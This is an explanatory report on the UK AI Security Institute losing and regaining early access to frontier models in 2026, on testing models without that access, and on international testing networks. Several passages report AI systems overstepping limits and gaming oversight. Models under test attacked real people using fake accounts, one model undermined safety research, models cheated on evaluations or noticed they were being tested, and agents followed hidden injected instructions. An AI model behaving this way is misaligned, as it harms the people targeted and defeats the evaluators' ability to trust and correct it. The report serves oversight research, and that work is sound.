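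Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) gives the same sequence but dates the White House's decision to late September. The sequence and the date can't both be right, because Anthropic had restricted the model on 1 September. Either the White House had made its wishes known before 1 September, as the official's mention of an existing policy suggests, or Anthropic acted before the request.

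Anthropic's decision to limit the model to American organisations does little to explain who wanted the limit. The Financial Times, as ITPro summarised it, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving similar American bodies access. The company may well have made that decision itself, knowing what the US government preferred. Its promise to coordinate any expansion of access with Washington suggests that it did not feel free to add AISI on its own initiative.

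### AISI's July incident

Some observers also wondered whether AISI had lost Anthropic's trust. AISI had disclosed the July incident on 4 August, a month before the launch. In that incident, models under test acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

The AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in those ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The counts overstate how often such behaviour arises independently, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

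AISI accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. The prompt was not the only cause, since models sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

The models' own judgement was also poor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation at AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, if researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar faults, though less prominently.

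After the incident AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before restarting them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it had made all three, with help from the NCSC:

- It tightened its controls on internet access.
- It added monitoring that follows a test as it runs.
- It reviewed the design of the tests and the systems they run on.

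AISI resumed most of its testing that week, although some of the security work remained.

The timing makes the incident a somewhat plausible explanation. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model while AISI's riskiest tests were on hold, and AISI regained access about ten days after announcing its repairs. A developer could reasonably have wanted to see the repairs before handing over another lightly guarded model.

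OpenAI's behaviour suggests otherwise. Its model had misbehaved in the same test, yet the company gave AISI GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later. AISI was also not the only tester with such problems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day. Anthropic had found four incidents in tests built by one outside partner, where a mistake had connected Claude to the internet. ITPro named the private testing company Irregular as the source of such mistakes, but Irregular was still allowed to assess GPT-6 Astra.

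Anthropic also kept working with AISI on the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside a separate analysis by AISI (2026). The joint timing suggests that Anthropic had not lost confidence in AISI as a tester. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

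No American official or company has publicly cited the incident as a reason for the exclusion. The incident may have made AISI easier to leave out, but US policy explains more of the decision, including why the request also went to OpenAI.

### What AISI missed and what it published

AISI missed four models before launch, all in September.

| Model | Did AISI test it before launch? | What AISI published |
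|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, around the end of August | Studies on 28 September and 1 December |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | No evaluation by late November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reportedly not | No evaluation by late November |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not | No evaluation by late November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, from 10 to 13 November | A study on 1 December |

AISI may have tested some of the missed models later without announcing it. In its October work on the July incident, AISI compared Mythos 5 with other models, which could have included one of the missed models. But a late test would have come too late to help the developer decide whether to launch or what to fix first.

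By December 2025, AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so it would probably have found some in these four too if it had tested them. CAISI or the companies' own testers may have caught the same ones.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) continued its public work during the interruption. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also released Transect, a free tool that helps testers follow what an AI agent did during a long task. In October it published two studies of biological AI. One showed that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard, although further training may undo it.

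None of this work required new access. AISI already had GPT-6 Astra, and it could download open-weight models and write software without any company's permission. AISI had clearly regained access to new OpenAI models by November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, with the cyber safeguards switched off, before the model's launch. The evidence that it regained access to new Anthropic models is weaker. The October study of Mythos 5 shows that the two organisations were cooperating, but on a model AISI already had by July.

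### Britain's reaction

British officials complained mostly in private. According to ITPro, the Financial Times reported that they were concerned about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In public, the Cabinet Office stressed that AISI was still collaborating with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's strongest model. Its spokesperson said that no country could tackle the risks alone, but did not criticise Washington.

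Burnham did not change course either. At the United Nations on 22 September he promised to work towards common international standards for AI safety and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue them. This was unlikely to please Trump, who wanted American developers largely to regulate themselves. According to Kommersant, Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

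Narayan lobbied the administration privately, according to the Telegraph's account in Butcher. He was due to give a speech in London on 12 October, the day after the news of the reversal, warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He was also due to announce stricter rules on how companies that run critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Butcher expected the tougher line to set the two governments at odds again almost immediately.

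AISI took a softer tone the same day. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help developers agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI had just regained its access, so it had good reason to reassure the companies, whatever ministers said about them. The episode also gave new support to proposals for a legal duty to let British testers see models, although the government still opposed one.

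### Why Washington changed its mind

The US government has given no public reason for the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The only reported cause is Narayan's lobbying, and that account would suit the British side.

Lobbying alone may not explain why the White House let AISI back in. In June, Starmer's office had reportedly pressed the White House for an exemption from the export order, without success. Narayan's request in October was easier to grant because it didn't require the White House to withdraw a legal order or publicly make an exception for one ally. By then, American agencies had also had Mythos 5.1 for more than a month and may have finished their review.

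The administration's general attitude was also changing. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters took the reversal as another sign of a softer position on international safety work. AISI's repairs, announced on 1 October, would have removed one possible objection to sharing. All of these could have contributed, and the public evidence does not show which mattered most.

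It is also unclear how much Washington conceded. The Telegraph reported that AISI could see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That would still let American agencies test each model first, leaving AISI with whatever time remained before launch. Oddly, the Telegraph included DeepMind, while Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Either the White House had also approached DeepMind, or the Telegraph was listing every large developer that works with AISI.

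### Why a request was enough

OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen earlier in the year that the US government could restrict an AI company's business. The June order had shut down Anthropic's two best models, and the Commerce Department could reimpose it. In March, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) said the label effectively blacklisted the company, though by May the White House was working on a way for agencies to get around it.

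By September, Anthropic had regained some favour. On the day Mythos 5.1 launched, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Axios that the company had "done what we asked". Two days later, a senior Pentagon official confirmed that the supply chain label still stood. Anthropic had therefore recently been rewarded for cooperating, and might still hope to have the label removed.

OpenAI had already complied with a similar request in June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Fear is an obvious motive, since the government had issued its export order against Anthropic about two weeks earlier, although Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before that order. Sam Altman told employees that this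 arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

Keeping a model from AISI costs a developer far less than limiting its customers. AISI pays nothing for access, the British memoranda contain no penalty, and most buyers will never notice that one tester was missing. Suppose, as an invented example, that replacing AISI's work would cost a company $1 million and another shutdown would cost it $200 million. If refusing the request raises the chance of a shutdown by more than one in 200, the company can expect to save money by complying. It could therefore have a financial reason to comply even if the government made no threat.

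A request is also harder to challenge than an order. The start-up Legion could sue over the June order because it came in a letter that could be tested against a statute. The September request had no published document, deadline or definition of the models covered. Someone might still have argued that it was coercive, but the two companies best placed to do so apparently raised no objection, according to Kommersant, citing Politico. Britain could not easily dispute the terms either, because it was not a party to them.

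The June order stopped access immediately and for everyone. A request could not have guaranteed that, because a company with a strong reason might have refused. But the White House did not need export law for the narrower aim of keeping a few models from one foreign institute. It could also end the restriction quietly, and it can quietly make the same request again. In November, a month after access returned, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI's way of working as having been under threat.

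### What 17 days can show

The interruption is good evidence that an institute loses influence over launches when it loses access to the models. Four models were launched without AISI's findings, and earlier work and goodwill could not make up for the missing findings. British ministers may be able to help restore access, but they needed weeks, and a developer may have only days between finishing a model and launching it.

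The episode is much weaker evidence about AISI's lasting influence, because AISI's public output during those weeks came largely from access it had gained earlier. The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December, 18 days later. With a delay that long, a 17-day loss of access could begin and end before any gap appeared in what AISI published.

AISI's knowledge also had little time to go out of date. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 9% in 17 days and 21% in the 40 days since the launch of Mythos 5.1, but almost sixfold in a year. A single new model can jump well ahead of that trend, but officials who relied on AISI's August results in early October were probably not badly misled, though they would be if they still relied on them a year later.

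AISI's own pause further complicates the comparison, because AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 for most of September even if Anthropic had supplied the model. The US request lost AISI perhaps two weeks of that work, from the end of the pause to the reported reversal. AISI lost more time on tests it had not paused, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards.

The exclusion was also too short for anyone to adjust to AISI's absence. Its staff had little reason to leave, its testing tools still worked, and companies had not built their launch schedules around other testers. British agencies could wait for AISI's next result instead of seeking advice elsewhere. A longer exclusion would have forced staff, companies and agencies to make these choices, which would have shown how much AISI's standing depended on its access to the newest models.

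## Testing without privileged access

An institute that lost access for longer than AISI did would have to work with what anyone can get: open-weight models, public versions of closed models, developers' published reports, and news of accidents and attacks. Testers can learn a good deal from these. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models from downloaded files, and researchers in Shanghai have tested American models to which their government has no early access. But the findings come later than those of testers with privileged access, and some models never become public.

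### Chinese models on American computers

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading its parameters and running them on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers never used Z.ai's service, so the company could not watch the tests or cut them short. They reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up properly.

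CAISI had published a broader study in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The largest gap was in software and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Safeguards differed even more. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

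The study served a political purpose from the start. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. CAISI's warning does not seem to have deterred most start-ups that use open models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of them depend on Chinese models, though the share might have been even higher without the warning.

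CAISI's later findings gave less support to Lutnick's message. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it reported that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

The same evaluation showed that V4 Pro was further behind American models than DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek's figures put it level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included unpublished tasks, which developers could not have trained their models on. On a well-known public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, they scored 44% and 60%.

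To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI adapted a method used to mark school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then looks for the values that best fit all the results. On its reporting scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

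Testers can do this kind of work quickly once a model is out. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, about five weeks after the release, and took about a month with GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was the fastest.

| Model | Released | Results published | Main cyber finding |
|---|---|---|---|
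| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Solved 40% of one set of hacking challenges; GPT-5 solved 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | About as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Averaged 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones; the best American models averaged 28.5 |

The assessment of Kimi K3 may not be an example of testing without the developer's help, because Moonshot had not yet released the parameters and it is unclear how the testers got access to the model. They had to leave out some tests because of the way it was hosted. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing safety organisation, reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. The report came three months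 after the assessment, which is too long a gap to credit the testers without other evidence.

### Privileged access as a yardstick

The institutes used privileged access even in these studies, because they needed other models to compare the Chinese ones with. CAISI ran the strongest American models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. On a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), GLM-5.2 scored 21, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Testers with only the public versions would have had no score for Mythos Preview, and refusals might have lowered the others. They could easily have concluded that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than it was.

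An institute that loses access can still use its old results for a while. If it tested Opus 4.6 beforehand, it can still tell whether a new Chinese model matches Opus 4.6, but not how much the best closed models have improved since.

In mid-2026, UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. An institute restricted to open-weight models gets none of that time, because it can't test a model until criminals can download it too.

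Testing without privileged access can still show defenders how cheap attacks are becoming. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far as the other two.

### American models tested in Shanghai

China has much less access to American models than Britain does. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes that Claude is officially unavailable in China, and The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials resent being refused even ordinary use of Anthropic's models.

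Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested American models anyway. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 with Chinese models. Their hacking test had 32 environments, and a model passed one if any of five attempts succeeded. The score combines four pass rates:

0.2*A* + 0.3*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*D*

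*A* covers 17 individual flaws, and *B* covers seven networks in which the model may have to identify the vulnerable machines. *C* covers five attacks that require moving from one machine to the next, and *D* covers three targets behind up-to-date firewalls.

Claude scored highest at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280 and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, at 0.190. The paper's table shows Claude and GPT-5.2 getting past one of the three firewalls, but according to its text, no model got past any. If the text is right, their scores fall to about 0.27 and 0.21, which doesn't change the order of the top three.

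Grok 4 scored 0.012, far below every other model. It may have been bad at hacking, refused the tasks, or had trouble with the testers' software. A tester in direct contact with the developer's engineers could quickly find out which.

The laboratory has a route to influence in China through its director, Zhou Bowen. According to AI Safety in China, he chairs the AI safety working group that the country's main AI standards body set up in March 2026. The tests could therefore inform Chinese standards without any American company's cooperation. Evidence that they have affected American companies is much harder to find.

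The findings also became outdated quickly. Liu and colleagues finished testing at the end of January and concluded that current models could not navigate a complex, multi-layered network. In April, Mythos Preview took over all of The Last Ones, a test network. It had no active defenders, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a Chinese official who relied on the January tests would have been badly prepared for the April result.

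### Public versions, company reports and incidents

Ordinary customer access has an advantage for testing safeguards, because testers face the same defences as a criminal with an account. Concordia AI has compared how well models from many developers resist 31 jailbreak methods. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that 40% of the models scored above 80, but only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently.

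Measuring ability is harder because safeguards interfere with the tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers tried Fable 5 in June, the model refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A tester who missed this could have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's. Developers can also restrict public access for particular groups. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, reported that experts expected Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 to hinder Chinese laboratories, even after the company withdrew part of its plan.

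Developers' own reports can fill some of the gaps. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, highlights a result that they thought Anthropic had played down. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research when given such work. The figure is public, but it came from AISI, which had tested the model with Anthropic's help. If institutes lose access, outsiders will find fewer results of this kind in system cards. Some developers already publish little. Z.ai, for example, released no cyber or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

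Incidents show what people and models do outside the laboratory. China's response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly there in early 2026, shows how much a government can do with public software. AI Safety in China reports that a government vulnerability database warned about certain versions in February. In March, the national cyber emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent leak data. It later wrote separate guidance for users, businesses, cloud companies and developers. Researchers from a state think tank and two universities disclosed a flaw and supplied a patch. None of this required privileged access, though people were already using the software when the warnings came.

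Institutes can also look for dangers before anyone reports an incident. The AI Security Institute studied 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what people use agents for. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A browser maker or a cyber agency can act on that finding regardless of what the latest closed model can do.

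### A delay of 63 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. Fable 5 was the first model of that class to go on general sale, on 9 June. An institute without privileged access would therefore have waited 63 days to test a similar model, and that model had strong safeguards.

In practice the wait would have been longer, because the export order soon took Fable 5 offline until 1 July, 85 days after the April announcement. If the institute had then tested the model as fast as CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it would have published around 1 August. AISI, which had early access, published its first results on Mythos Preview in April and more in May.

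The delay would have harmed some kinds of influence much more than others:

- Developers can't use late findings to decide whether to launch. AISI found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but an outsider could have reported them only after customers had the model. Anthropic could still have repaired them, since it controls the servers.
- The British government could have given organisations the same basic security advice without testing Mythos Preview. It would have had no evidence of its own about how urgent the matter was, and would have had to rely mostly on Anthropic, which was selling the model.
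- Public debate about whether Anthropic was exaggerating took place in the spring. A test published in August could have corrected the record, but people had to decide in April how seriously to take the company's claims.
- Methods would have suffered least. Other institutes can use a good test whichever model its designers tried it on. But designers need strong models to find out whether a new test is hard enough, so a long exclusion would eventually harm this work too.

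At AISI's February estimate of the doubling time, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows by about 36% in 63 days. Being 63 days behind would therefore cause only a modest error for most advice to defenders. However, Mythos Preview was well above the trend, and an institute relying on the trend alone would have missed the jump when it mattered most.

### Is early access overvalued?

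Some critics think governments attach too much importance to seeing models first. RUSI warned that pre-release access might come to be seen as better in itself or as a mark of exclusivity. What a model can do in a real attack depends heavily on the software around it and the user's skill. Developers concede that many of their tests are harmless substitutes for real tasks and that scores vary with the setup. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

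According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, so models that behave well before launch may behave worse afterwards. The AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find. Many organisations could probably gain more from fixing weak passwords and old software than from news of the latest model.

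These are good reasons to distrust forecasts made before launch and to keep testing afterwards with the tools attackers use, but much weaker reasons to give up early access, because an institute also uses it to get flaws fixed. Testers can report a universal jailbreak, which works in many settings, without predicting who will use it. RUSI itself expects that, as models become more sophisticated, outside testers will need more access to help developers find such flaws.

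How much is lost by waiting until release to test a model depends on the type of release. UK AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A developer keeps those powers over a closed model and can still repair it after release, as Anthropic did with a new classifier for Fable 5. However, customers were without the model while Anthropic made that repair. Anthropic could have made the same repair before launch without interrupting anyone's work.

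### Models that never reach the public

The case for relying on public models depends on every important model eventually becoming public, which may stop being true. In April Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars the evaluator from publishing results about models that the company uses only internally. A developer that considered a later model even more dangerous could decide never to give outsiders access.

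Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the dangers from theft, employees and the model itself would remain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls for safeguards during development as well as before deployment, and lists malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers. OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

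If a company used a model internally but never released it, an institute without privileged access would face an indefinite delay rather than one of 63 days. It would have no public version to test and perhaps no system card to read, since companies usually write those for a launch. It might learn of the model only from an accident, a leak or a company's general risk report. Its estimates of the frontier would also be misleading, because they would describe the best models on sale while companies were using much stronger ones internally.

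Even an institute with the usual pre-deployment access might not see a model that a company never deploys. It would need to examine how the company uses and guards its models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun some of this work. In July it described its staff's attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models internally. Such findings could change how a company handles a model it never intends to sell, but AISI needs the company's permission to do the testing.

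Without that permission, an institute might have to wait until an open-weight developer released an equally capable model, which anyone else could then download too. The estimated delay of four to seven months starts when a closed model is released, and the company may have used that model internally for some time before then.

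## Networks of institutes and shared testing standards

An institute that loses access to new models may not be able to regain it through partners abroad. AISI belongs to an international network of ten institutes and government offices that share testing methods and run joint tests. But each member has to arrange its own access, and membership did not protect AISI when the US government shut it out in June and September 2026. The network has been more useful for agreeing on how to test, which requires much less from developers than giving access to models.

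### The network and its American founder

Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. China is not a member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations.

In December 2025, members of the international network of AI institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would become the network's coordinator.

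The American institute, CAISI, founded the network, hosted the San Diego meeting and is open about its national aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests there.

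The United States' commitment to the network is less clear. Chatham House wrote in June 2026 that the country belonged to it "on paper", and described the network as loose and not designed for political action. American officials have taken part in some of its work, including a meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian government. The United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul a year later.

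On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), which named the network as a body that could make test results easier to compare. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a common format and create a public repository. The United States did not sign, but neither did five other members of the network, so this is weak evidence that the United States is pulling away. The developers promised to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which gives AISI no new right to see a model.

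### What the joint tests covered

The network has run three joint tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025, and the members published findings from the third in July 2025.

| Exercise | Subject | Models | US among the testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already published | Yes |
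| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Two open-weight models | Not listed |
| July 2025 | Fraud, data leaks and cyber attacks by AI agents | Unnamed; the fraud and leak tests used one open and one closed model as agents | Not listed |

The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names the nine members that took part in the second exercise. The same nine carried out the third, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Singapore's institute led the tests of fraud and data leaks, and AISI led the cyber tests. The Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

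For the fraud and leak tests, each agent attempted the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, including French and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A few were vague enough to cause an accident, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The testers simulated all the tools, so no agent could do real harm.

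The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. The best scores in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%. Acting safely therefore appears harder for models than answering safely, but the scores measure more than safety. A model also failed if it refused an innocent task, and agents could not carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The testers ran each model only once in each language. With 156 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

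Seah and colleagues cared more about the method than the scores. They compared two other models' verdicts on the agents' behaviour with those of human reviewers. One model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. In one case they classed moving money out of stolen accounts as innocent. An institute that relied on automatic scoring alone would have overestimated the agents' safety.

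There is no public evidence that any of these exercises used an unreleased model. The first two used models that anyone could download. The third is less certain because the testers did not name the models. However, they chose the agents for their size, openness and ability to use tools, and they cited the developers' own statements about which languages the models supported. These details are consistent with models already on the market.

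Most participants hardly needed access to the models. Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests and sent the records to the other members, who had translated the tasks and then judged the answers. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Members have tested unreleased models together only in pairs. In 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 with the company's consent.

### Why each member needs its own access

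AISI usually tests a closed model through a connection to the developer's computers, so it has no copy to lend. It could let a Canadian or Japanese tester use the connection only if the developer agreed. Developers also share unreleased models and the design of their safeguards in confidence. An institute that passed this material to nine others would risk losing access to the developer's next model.

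Export rules can add another barrier. Under the June order, CAISI could keep testing Anthropic's new models, but Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence before a British tester seconded to CAISI could take part.

In practice, each member negotiates with developers separately. AISI published its first tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the European Commission was still seeking access. Anthropic had only recently offered the Commission access when Chatham House wrote about the talks on 3 June. Singapore, another founding member, signed its own memorandum with Anthropic on 14 October. Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that the company promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Singapore would have had less reason to seek that promise if it could rely on AISI's access.

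Institutes can share methods and general findings more easily. In October 2026, about 30 Japanese and Korean researchers and engineers met for two days in what *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) called the first joint technical workshop between their institutes. The Koreans presented work on red-teaming models that handle more than text. Britain and Canada went further that month in their *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026), promising regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and agreeing to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

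They also agreed to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. An early warning about a dangerous new model is probably the most useful thing a partner could give an institute without access. But most of the network is outside the alliance, and a partner can warn only about models it has seen. Canada depends on the same American companies and government as Britain. If Washington restricts access for all foreigners, as it did in June, Britain's other partners will lose access when Britain does.

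Some findings are also too dangerous to publish. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper that Canada's institute wrote for the Seoul meeting, which argued that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyber attacks or weapons. This is sensible advice for publication, but another institute would need some of those details to check a finding or to find out whether a different model has the same flaw.

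### "Trusted partners" at the G7

The June order briefly made shared access an issue for heads of government. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after Anthropic shut down its models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. Several delegates raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Lutnick at the opening dinner.

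The scheme might not have helped the network, because Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea are not in the G7, and a government could have been a trusted partner without having an institute. As far as is publicly known, nothing came of it. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that the leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI, and notes that the G7 has no formal powers. Lutnick exempted only American organisations before he lifted the order.

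In September Canada proposed a more ambitious body, which its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called a "technology stability board," to evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Its members lack the access to models that this would require, so the United States would have to join and supply it.

The G7's digital ministers were more cautious when they met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement favoured using existing bodies, such as the network and international and European standards organisations, and included a special high-level group only as an option. The network therefore still had at least some standing in a forum that the United States attended.

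### The guidance of July 2026

In April, British ministers promised that guidance on testing would be ready for the network's July meeting, and the members finished it on time. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is for outside testers, particularly those new to the work. It covers tests that software can score and is written for testers using existing sets of questions. It leaves out uplift studies and tests of agents and safeguards, and does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It therefore covers almost none of AISI's best-known work, which is on cyber ranges and jailbreaks.

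The advice is practical within these limits. The network tells testers to record whether safeguards were on, keep complete logs and check automatic judges against human ones. It also warns that models may cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, or behave differently when they notice signs of a test. Seah and colleagues had run into two of these problems in the joint exercise, where automatic judges were unreliable and some agents remarked that their surroundings were simulated. The exercise may well have shaped the advice, although other researchers had reported the same problems.

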